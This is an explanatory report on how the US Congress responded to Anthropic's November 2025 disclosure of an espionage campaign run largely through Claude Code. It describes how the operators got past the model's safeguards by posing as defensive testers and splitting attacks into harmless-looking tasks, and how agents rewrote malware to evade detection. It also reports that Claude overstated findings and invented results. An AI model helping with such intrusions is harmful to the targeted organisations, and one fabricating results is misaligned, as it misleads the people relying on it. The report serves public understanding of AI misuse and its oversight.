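# How the US Congress responded to the AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

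## The espionage campaign and the powers Congress had to look into it

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, reported that a hacking group had used one of its products to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Members of the US House and Senate responded with letters, requests for testimony and a hearing on 17 December 2025. The campaign was an early occasion for Congress to find out what an AI system had done and decide whether to act. More AI hacking cases followed in 2026, some of them with no human attacker behind the break-in.

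Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is both an interested party and the source of most of the evidence. The central document is its 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The attribution to China, the number of targets and the AI's share of the work all depend on the company's own statements. Outside researchers soon disputed parts of the account, and Anthropic later gave Congress a sworn version of it.

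### AI agents and Claude Code

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task with little human direction between steps. Unlike a plain chatbot, which returns text and stops, an agent runs in a loop: the model chooses an action, a tool performs it, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action.

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Overview* of the product, it reads a programmer's code, edits files and runs commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a programmer who asks it to fix failing tests. Claude Code runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The programmer does not have to say which files to open or which commands to use.

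Claude Code can run any command that its user could type at the same computer, including commands that operate a network scanner. It can also start subagents, which work separately on part of a task and send back a summary. The user decides how much it may do without asking. In the manual setting it requests permission before each file edit or command, and in other settings it asks less often. These requests protect a user from the agent's mistakes, but they don't protect a third party when the user is the attacker.

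### The campaign, phase by phase

GTG-1002 built a software framework around Claude Code. The framework kept track of each operation, handed tasks to several instances of Claude at once and connected them to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. Anthropic divided the operation that followed into six phases.

Human operators chose the targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Because Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, the operators deceived it about the purpose of the work. Claude was otherwise little involved in this first phase.

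In the second phase, Claude catalogued the targets' systems, examined how users logged in to them and noted possible weaknesses. It worked on several organisations in parallel and kept a separate record for each. In one successful intrusion, it mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the databases and other systems most worth reaching.

Claude then tested the weaknesses it had found, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the code worked and reported to the human operator, who had to approve the step from testing to a real attack. Anthropic said that in one such sequence, from the first scan to gaining a foothold in the network and exploring it, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack.

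Inside a network, Claude collected usernames, passwords and digital certificates and tested which other systems each one gave access to. Security specialists call this lateral movement. The operators reviewed the stolen credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

Humans directed the work least in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, Claude queried databases, extracted records, searched them for proprietary information and sorted the results by intelligence value. Anthropic's second set of timings covers a database operation of this type, in which Claude worked for two to six hours and a human operator spent five to twenty minutes, approving at the end what to take.

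The last phase was documentation, which Claude did throughout the campaign. It kept structured files on the services it had found, the credentials and data it had stolen, and the progress of each attack. These files let one operator hand over to another or resume an operation after a break. Anthropic saw evidence that GTG-1002 passed its continuing access to additional teams once the first intrusions had met their aims.

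### How much of the work the AI did

Anthropic estimated that the AI performed 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, but did not publish how it calculated the figures. The 80 to 90 percent figure covers only tactical work, and people also chose whom to attack and built the framework. Anthropic's plain-language summary (2025), which has the same title as the report, omits this qualifier and applies the figure to the whole campaign.

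The human share looks even smaller when measured by time. Two minutes of review for an hour of AI work is about 3 percent of the total, and twenty minutes for six hours is about 5 percent. But time is a poor measure of control, because an operator who reads for five minutes and then approves a break-in has made the decision that everything else depends on. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions in each hacking campaign. The true human share may also be higher than the estimate, because Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, not what GTG-1002 did by hand or with another company's model.

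Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets, but named no victims and gave no exact count. It wrote that the AI had gained access to high-value targets, including major technology corporations and government agencies, and called this the first documented case of its kind. Anthropic did not say in its report whether any of those agencies were American, which is an obvious question for a member of Congress to ask.

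Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It said it had obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source software that security professionals use to test networks, such as scanners and password crackers. Its own programming mostly connected that software to Claude. A sceptic can fairly conclude that the campaign involved no new hacking technique. Anthropic drew a more worrying conclusion, that if ordinary tools are enough, groups with less money and experience could attempt attacks on this scale. According to Anthropic's own evidence, the campaign was new because a few people could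 supervise many intrusions at once. In a case Anthropic had described earlier in 2025, humans still directed the operations themselves.

### From detection to publication

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, after its monitoring picked up the sustained activity. It did not say when the attacks began. Over the next ten days it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It did not name those authorities, say which day it first contacted them, or make clear how many of the 30 organisations it notified.

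Anthropic published its report on 13 November 2025, about two months after the campaign was detected. A day later it corrected the plain-language summary, which had given the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. The attack had made thousands of requests, often several per second, so the first version overstated the rate by a factor of hundreds.

Anthropic urged security teams to try using AI for defence and other developers to invest in safeguards. It also called for more sharing of threat intelligence, meaning signs of an attack that help others detect or block it. It did not ask Congress to do anything. Anthropic said it should keep releasing models that can do this because the same abilities help defenders, and noted that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. The argument has some force, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, because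 the company sells Claude to defenders.

### The agencies and the 2015 information-sharing law

Several federal bodies had a possible role in such a case. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates federal cybersecurity policy from the White House. Congress created it in January 2021, and its head is the President's principal adviser on cybersecurity, according to *Leadership Is Needed to Address Cybersecurity Threats and Challenges* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The legal publication Lawfare describes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, as the country's lead cyber agency.

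The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, giving it access to their major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

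CAISI has since been renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its official NIST page. The duties listed there include evaluating models for cybersecurity risks and assessing foreign systems, but not investigating how a customer misused an American company's model after its release.

These bodies' responsibilities were still changing a year later. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A 2026 analysis in Lawfare doubted that ONCD was driving the administration's response to AI-based cyber risks.

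The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share data on cyber threats with each other or with the government. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, describes the law's terms in its briefing *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A company that follows the rules is protected from liability, including under antitrust law, and the information it shares is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements. In return, the company must remove personal information from what it shares.

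The law does not specifically address artificial intelligence. Its programme is for sharing "indicators", such as a malicious website or a new attack technique, that suggest an attack is imminent, under way or complete. A developer's evidence may instead be a customer's account history or the instructions the customer gave a model. Some observers want Congress to widen the definitions so that companies know which information the law covers.

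Congress had also let the law's protections expire on 30 September 2025. It restored them on 12 November, the day before Anthropic published, through the bill that reopened the federal government (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). Anthropic's ten-day response probably ended just before the lapse, but any sharing in the six weeks that followed took place without the law's protections. Nothing in the November 2025 report indicates that this held Anthropic back. Congress has since passed more short extensions, and a stopgap now keeps the law in force until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run through 2035.

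A separate 2022 statute makes reporting compulsory for certain organisations that suffer a cyber incident or pay a ransom. By that description, the duty would fall on a hacked company, not on the developer of the tool the hackers used. Neither statute required Anthropic to explain itself to Congress, so members who wanted to know more would have to ask the company or compel it to answer.

### What Congress could do

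The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court has long treated them as part of the power to make laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a committee must stay within the subjects that its chamber has assigned to it, and its inquiry must serve a legislative purpose. The second condition is easy to meet, because the inquiry can concern a law that Congress might need in future and does not have to lead to a bill. House rules let committees subpoena private entities as well as public ones, so a House committee could subpoena Anthropic.

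The tools differ mainly in whether the recipient has to cooperate.

| Tool | What it is | Must a company comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Written questions or requests from one or more members | No |
| Request for testimony | A committee's letter inviting a witness | No; the witness may decline or send someone else |
| Closed briefing | A private session for members or their staff | No |
| Hearing | A session, usually public, at which witnesses answer members' questions | Only if a subpoena orders the witness to attend |
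| Question for the record | A member's written question to a witness after a hearing, which the committee may print with the answer | Not without a subpoena |
| Subpoena | A committee's legally binding order to testify or hand over documents | Yes, unless a privilege or other legal ground excuses it |
| Bill | A proposed law | Only once it becomes law |

Any member of Congress can write a letter, but a member who does not chair a committee has no authority to open an official investigation or issue a subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). This includes the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee. These members can still ask a company to cooperate voluntarily and publicise a refusal.

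Most congressional fact-finding is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service calls staff contacts, briefings and document requests the "unseen but predominant components" of investigations. These methods are quicker than a legal fight, and a company may speak more freely about an unresolved security problem in private. But the public and most of Congress cannot check what the company said. The Supreme Court also observed in 1927 that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete".

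A hearing puts answers on the record, often under oath, though many committees let the chair decide whether to require an oath. Each member of a House committee can question each witness for up to five minutes. That is little time to establish how an AI agent got through a company's safeguards, particularly when each new questioner may change the subject. A committee can also close a hearing, but it then normally needs a majority vote to release the testimony. For longer questioning, a committee can use a deposition, a private interview under oath that its lawyers can conduct without a member present. In the Congress that began in 2025, the House let every standing committee except the Rules Committee take depositions.

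Questions for the record partly make up for the short rounds. Members submit them after the hearing, the committee sends them to the witness, and the usual deadline is two to four weeks, according to Research!America (2026), an advocacy group. It describes the answers as part of the official record. However, Heitshusen (2026), in *Senate Committee Hearings*, and the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* both list them among the materials that a committee may print, so the public may never see some answers.

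Of these tools, only a subpoena can force a company to produce its internal records. Nearly all House committees let the chair issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. Senate chairs generally need the ranking member's consent, except on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee, where notice is enough.

A subpoena is binding, but enforcing it can take time. If someone wilfully refuses to comply, the full chamber can refer them to the Justice Department for criminal contempt, which carries up to a year in prison. Prosecutors then decide whether to bring the case, and even a conviction may not produce the documents. The chamber can instead file a civil suit for a court order. The Senate has a statute for such suits and in the previous Congress approved one against the chief executive of Steward Health Care,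 a private company. The House has no equivalent statute, though it has won cases in court. The federal ban on false statements covers committee investigations, with or without a subpoena.

Congress has leverage over federal agencies that it lacks over private developers, because it sets agencies' budgets and the Senate confirms many of their leaders. Apart from issuing a subpoena, a committee can pressure a private developer only through publicity and the prospect of legislation. A bill could change the rules for every frontier developer, for example by requiring them to report misuse of their models, but it would have to pass both chambers and would normally need the President's signature.

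The Congressional Research Service also describes two patterns of oversight, which the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named in 1984. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on outsiders to report problems and then concentrates on those. McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about federal agencies, but the events of November 2025 fit the second pattern, although the warning came from the company whose product the attackers had used. Congress learned of the campaign publicly when Anthropic chose to disclose it, and began with the facts Anthropic had selected.

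## Doubts about the report and the first reactions in Congress

Within a day of the report's publication, security researchers were asking how anyone outside Anthropic could check it. They also questioned how much of the work the AI had done, whether the campaign was new and why Anthropic blamed China. In public comments during the same two weeks, Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Andrew Garbarino took the company's account as fact.

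### Missing technical indicators

Investigators who publish a report on a break-in usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the internet addresses, domain names and files that the attackers used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explained that an organisation that finds the same traces in its own systems can infer that the same attackers have been there. Anthropic published none with its report. Murray contrasted this with a recent publication on Chinese state espionage, in which CISA and its foreign counterparts included detailed indicators.

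The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that "there's nothing in the report" for defenders to act on, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The technology news site The Stack quoted a pseudonymous specialist, djnn, who wanted to know which tools the attackers had used, what information they had taken and how a security team could recognise an AI agent in its network.

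Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the public. This partly answers the complaint, because the recipients could search their own networks, but nobody else could, and independent researchers had nothing to test. Publishing indicators was also feasible in cases like this. The Stack noted that the security firm Volexity had included them in an October 2025 report on a group, believed to be linked to China, that used AI models in its operations.

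Anthropic gave more detail in its next large report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026. The report names the malware that one espionage group used and includes a section headed "Indicators of compromise".

### How much Claude did

Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work drew a different objection. The company gave two main arguments for the AI's autonomy. At the peak, several requests arrived per second, which Anthropic said "proves" that no human was directing each step. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote as text, which suggested that it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person.

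Both arguments help to rule out a hacker typing questions to a chatbot, but neither shows what percentage of the work Claude did. A program that sends Claude thousands of requests may leave the important choices to Claude, or the people who wrote it may have built most of those choices into it. Speed was also the one fact that Anthropic had to correct in its plain-language summary, a day after publishing it.

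Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know "which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which standard tools could have done. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

Klein's interview with CyberScoop filled some gaps in the report and made the human role look larger. He said that people built the framework, which was the hardest part of the system, and that an operator then entered a target and clicked a button. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. He also described a human check between Claude's first survey of a target and the start of penetration testing, when it probed for ways in. In the worked example that Anthropic published, the operator first appears later, after Claude has written and tested an exploit. The example may simply omit the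 earlier check, but anyone who relied on it would undercount the human checks.

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could have got such good results from Claude. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" when other users got refusals and nonsense. Tentler seems to have misread the figure. Anthropic was estimating the share of the work that Claude did, not how often it obeyed or succeeded. Anthropic reported that Claude often invented results and that the attackers got into only a handful of about 30 targets. Murray thought the invented results might explain the low success rate.

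His question about refusals was fair, though. Anthropic answered that the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless by itself.

### Whether the campaign was new

Beaumont said that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. AI-assisted hacking also predated the campaign. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, listed earlier cases. Microsoft and OpenAI had both reported that state-linked groups were using AI, and in August 2025 Anthropic had described Chinese hackers who used its models against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. Researchers at New York University had also built a similar framework that automated large parts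 of a ransomware attack.

Anthropic claimed that this was the first documented large-scale attack carried out without substantial human intervention, a narrower claim than its critics sometimes implied. Klein called it "the most autonomous misuse we've seen". None of the earlier cases that the critics cited clearly contradicts this. Volexity, for example, concluded that the group it studied used AI models to "assist with" operations. But the claim depends on the word "substantial", and so on Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did, which nobody outside the company could check. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took a sensible middle position. He said that the campaign still relied on people for key parts, but that it showed hackers could hand large parts of their work to AI.

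### The attribution to China

Anthropic wrote that it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but its report did not explain why. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. He said that its operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, but that he could not disclose all the evidence.

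The working hours are weak evidence, since a careful impostor could imitate them. Overlapping infrastructure is stronger evidence because it can link a campaign to particular past operations, but Klein did not identify the infrastructure or the earlier groups.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them when they could use their own private models. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude worked well for the task and the hackers thought the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's later cases make that more plausible, because they include a Russian espionage group that also ran its operations with Claude. Anthropic's September 2026 report attributed the 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. The report used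 the same word for other groups, so this may not mean that Anthropic had become less confident.

China responded officially on 14 November, when a Bloomberg reporter raised the accusation at a press conference. According to the transcript published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said that he was not familiar with the specifics. He called such accusations groundless and said that China opposed hacking and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". He did not address Anthropic's specific claims. He was right that the published report lacked evidence, but that does not indicate who carried out the attacks.

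### Murphy, LeCun and the charge of regulatory capture

Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote on social media on the day of publication that AI would "destroy us" unless regulating it became "a national priority tomorrow", Common Dreams reported. He did not say what the regulation should contain.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture usually means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. The Stack quoted LeCun accusing Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies "so that open source models are regulated out of existence". Open models are ones that anyone can download and run, and LeCun had his own interest in them because Meta had released many. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, had made a similar accusation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses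 Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. He was still making it in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) summarised his view that Anthropic wanted strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

Nothing Anthropic asked for in November 2025 fits LeCun's description, since the company advised defenders and other developers but proposed no law. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who had pushed for state rules on large AI developers, said the industry wanted a federal ban on such rules, but he explicitly excluded Anthropic from that claim. This shows that Anthropic was more open to regulation than its rivals, which a critic like Sacks would count as evidence for his own view.

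On 2 December, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee and cited the campaign as evidence of the stakes. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) asked for tighter export controls on AI chips and the equipment that makes them. He wanted Congress and the administration to consider keeping companies headquartered in China away from American frontier models. He also proposed voluntary international standards, which could start by urging developers to test models before release and publish the results.

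None of these proposals would outlaw open models, but a rule against Chinese access would be hard to reconcile with releasing a frontier model openly, so a company such as Meta could reasonably object. The proposals would also have helped Anthropic commercially. It had already barred companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, at what it said was some cost to itself, and a general rule would have imposed the same cost on its competitors. Chhabra expected the voluntary standards to create "a stronger preference for transparent American AI models" in allied countries. This supports a milder charge than LeCun's, that Anthropic used the campaign to argue for policies that would also help its business. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic's account of the campaign was true, since a company can gain from publishing the truth.

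On 26 November, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Its chair, the New York Republican Garbarino, said in a statement that day that a foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system for "nearly an entire cyber operation with minimal human involvement", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). He treated the attribution as settled and went further than Klein, who had stressed two weeks earlier how much human work the framework had needed.

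### What later evidence settled

Doubt about whether AI agents could do this kind of work did not last long. In December 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents against ten paid professionals on the computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. Everyone started with an ordinary student account. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model directs a changing group of subagents. Each weakness earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, with severity points ranging from 8 for a critical flaw to 1 for an informational one. Participants lost some difficulty points if they confirmed a weakness without exploiting it.

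| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (an earlier hacking agent) with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |

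The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and cost about $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues gave for a professional. The GPT-5 version beat five of the ten and cost about $18 an hour.

Two of the results are directly relevant to the dispute over Anthropic's report. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, refused the task outright. The mixed version of ARTEMIS used the same model for its subagents and met no refusals, which the researchers attributed to how the surrounding software framed and divided the work. This is close to what Anthropic said GTG-1002 had done, and it answers Tentler's question. ARTEMIS also made the kind of mistake Anthropic had described, reporting successful logins with default passwords when the website had sent it back to the login page.

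The experiment's conditions were easier than those a spy would face because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. It therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can avoid detection. The sample was too small for statistical tests, and OpenAI provided part of the funding as an unrestricted gift.

Some specialists still saw firm limits to what AI could do in hacking that month. In CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, Andy Piazza of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that AI-written malware mostly drew on published exploits, which ordinary monitoring tools catch easily. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, which sells AI-based security testing, said that agents lost track of long tasks and often got in each other's way when several worked together.

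Anthropic's September 2026 report describes agents that got past some of these limits. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote any that was detected until it no longer was. This weakens Beaumont's point that defenders could already detect the techniques. In another case, criminals collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers of a software provider in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic wrote that the method it documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

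These cases again come from Anthropic, which selected them as the most notable of the period, so they do not show how common such attacks are. One has some outside support, because Microsoft had published its own report in July 2026 on the method the Russian group used to steal data through hotel wifi. Together with the university experiment, this evidence leaves little reason to doubt that agents can carry out most of the steps in Anthropic's account of GTG-1002.

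Official documents that mention the campaign mostly repeat Anthropic's version, so they do little to establish that GTG-1002 carried out the attacks as the company described. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* presents the attribution as Anthropic's own. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, lists the campaign under a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. MITRE's description follows Anthropic's report closely, down to the order of the steps, so it is poor evidence that MITRE investigated separately.

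Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in March 2026 about an operation that used "an AI tool". Defense One (2026) described it as a China-run extortion scheme from August 2025 whose targets included hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. That case is separate from the espionage campaign. The government was better placed than any outside researcher to say whether the espionage campaign had reached American agencies. Senators Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire) and Ernst (Republican, Iowa) asked the National Cyber Director about attacks on government agencies and contractors, and whether any had succeeded.

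## The House and Senate letters of November and December 2025

On 26 November 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee wrote about the espionage campaign to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud and Eddy Zervigon of Quantum Xchange, which sells protection against future code-breaking computers. The committee asked all three chief executives to testify on 17 December, but only one came to the hearing. On 2 December, Senators Hassan and Ernst sent the National Cyber Director six questions, which appear to have had no public answer. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra testified to another group of senators the same day.

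### What the House committee requested

Three Republican chairmen signed each House letter: Garbarino for the full committee, Andy Ogles of Tennessee for its cybersecurity subcommittee and Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma for its oversight subcommittee. They sent copies to the ranking Democrats on the same three panels, Bennie Thompson, Eric Swalwell and Shri Thanedar. None of the Democrats signed, but Thompson welcomed the "strong bipartisan interest in this topic" in a written statement for the hearing.

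The chairmen gave the executives a week to confirm that they would attend. They requested only testimony, not documents or written answers, and did not mention a subpoena. CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* noted that some security experts were still asking Anthropic for more technical detail. The committee could have requested that detail, in confidence if necessary, along with simple facts missing from the November 2025 report, such as the date Anthropic first contacted the government. Members could then have used their five-minute rounds for harder questions.

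The three letters share most of their text, including a long summary of Anthropic's report. They differ mainly in the reason for inviting each executive. In the letter to Kurian, the House Homeland Security Committee warned that hackers could adapt the same techniques to break into large cloud platforms that government and business depend on. The chairmen wanted his views on securing those platforms, using AI to defend them and limiting their misuse.

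The House Homeland Security Committee gave Zervigon a more speculative reason. Spies can steal encrypted data now and store it until a quantum computer can decrypt it, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". The chairmen feared that adversaries would combine this tactic with AI-run intrusions, and wanted advice on preparing federal and commercial networks. They did not claim that GTG-1002 had combined the two, and they cited no source for the connection. They also did not tell Kurian that the group had attacked Google's cloud.

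Amodei received the shortest explanation. The chairmen invited him in recognition of "the central role Anthropic plays in detecting and disrupting this activity" and did not list the subjects they wanted him to cover. They treated Anthropic mainly as the company that had caught the spies, although it had also supplied the tool the spies used. If they had been more interested in Anthropic as a supplier, they might have asked how the attackers opened their accounts and how long they worked before anyone at the company noticed.

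The House Homeland Security Committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), described the case less accurately than the letters did. It referred to an autonomous attack "against the U.S. company", as if Anthropic had been the victim. It also quoted the passage on quantum decryption as if it came from all three letters, when it appears only in the letter to Zervigon.

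The release then listed two cybersecurity bills by Ogles that the House had passed in November. One would renew a cybersecurity grant programme for state and local governments and cover systems that use AI. The other would create a task force, led by CISA and the FBI, on Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The committee had approved both bills before Anthropic disclosed the campaign. As the release described them, neither would place any duty on AI developers.

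### Why the committee said the case mattered

The chairmen wrote that the incident mattered for homeland security because it showed what a well-resourced state group could now do with commercially available American AI. In their view, AI agents let such a group work faster, attack several targets at once and spend less on a long campaign. They added that the same abilities could help defenders. A week earlier, Garbarino had similarly argued on Bloomberg television that people could not keep up with AI-driven attacks unless they used AI themselves.

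The chairmen also wrote that all this was possible "even when providers maintain strong safeguards and respond rapidly to signs of misuse". They accepted Anthropic's view of its own performance before the company had testified. But the attackers had got past those safeguards, and Anthropic had not yet said how long they had been at work before it detected them, so the strength of the safeguards and the speed of the response were still questions for the hearing.

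The chairmen were otherwise careful. They kept the qualifier "tactical" when they repeated Anthropic's estimate that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, and they mentioned that Claude had exaggerated its progress and invented results. Garbarino's press statement of the same day was less careful than the letter he had signed, as was some of the coverage. CyberScoop reported that the members had called the incident "a significant inflection point", but the chairmen had attributed that description to Anthropic's report and the press.

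The chairmen cited House Rule X, which divides subjects among the committees, as their authority. The rule gives the Homeland Security Committee the main responsibility for overall homeland security policy, which can reasonably include foreign attacks on American networks. It also gives the committee special oversight of "all Government activities relating to homeland security". The chairmen quoted this phrase in letters to three private companies, although it covers only government activities. This had no practical effect, because a committee needs no special power to invite a witness. The same rule gave the chairmen good grounds to ask CISA what it knew about the campaign, but no government official was on the witness list.

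### The change of witnesses

Quantum Xchange told Axios that Zervigon planned to testify, but Anthropic and Google did not immediately respond to Axios's questions. The committee named its witnesses on 15 December, two days before the hearing, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairmen Ogles, Brecheen Announce Hearing With Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange* (2025). Anthropic was sending Logan Graham, head of its Frontier Red Team, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Google was sending Royal Hansen, its vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering. The committee had also added a fourth witness, Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who had once led security work at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

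In that announcement, the committee gave no reason for the substitutions. Ogles gave none when he introduced the witnesses, according to the official transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have explained the change publicly.

The committee's wording suggests that it was flexible from the start about who would testify. In its letters, it asked the three chief executives to testify in person, but its press release of the same day referred to "representatives from each company", and its announcement of 15 December used nearly the same phrase. Without a subpoena, the committee could not have compelled Amodei or Kurian to testify. Amodei had testified to the Senate in July 2023, so he did not always refuse such invitations. He may have had another commitment, or Anthropic may have preferred to send a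 technical specialist or wanted to spare him public questioning about the misuse of its product. The public evidence does not favour any of these explanations.

Graham was well qualified to discuss what AI models can do, since his team had studied their hacking abilities since late 2022. But Anthropic's threat intelligence team, under Jacob Klein, had identified the operation, and Amodei was best placed to make commitments for the company. By accepting Graham, the committee gave up the chance to question either man in public. The change of witness at Google probably mattered less. Hansen did not run the cloud business, but he was responsible for securing Google's technical infrastructure, which was close to what the chairmen wanted to discuss.

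More senior people from Anthropic later met the committee in private. Jack Clark, a co-founder, briefed members of both parties in March 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that Garbarino's private roundtables with technology executives were still going on in April.

### The senators' questions to the National Cyber Director

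Hassan and Ernst wrote to Sean Cairncross, who had become National Cyber Director in August 2025. Hassan was a senior member of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and Ernst sat on the Armed Services Committee and its cyber subcommittee, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. They signed as individual senators, not on behalf of either committee. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Hassan (2025) released, they asked for answers to six questions by 9 January 2026:

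1. When did Anthropic notify Cairncross's office, or one of the agencies it coordinates with, about the attack?
2. Which US agencies had been involved in the investigation and response, and how were they helping Anthropic and the affected organisations?
3. Was there evidence that the group had targeted US government agencies or contractors, and had any of those attacks succeeded?
4. Did the office know of other cases in which someone had used an autonomous AI agent in a similar way for a cyberattack?
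5. How would the office work with the private sector, and AI companies in particular, to limit such attacks and reduce the damage they cause?
6. How could Congress best support the office in countering the threat?

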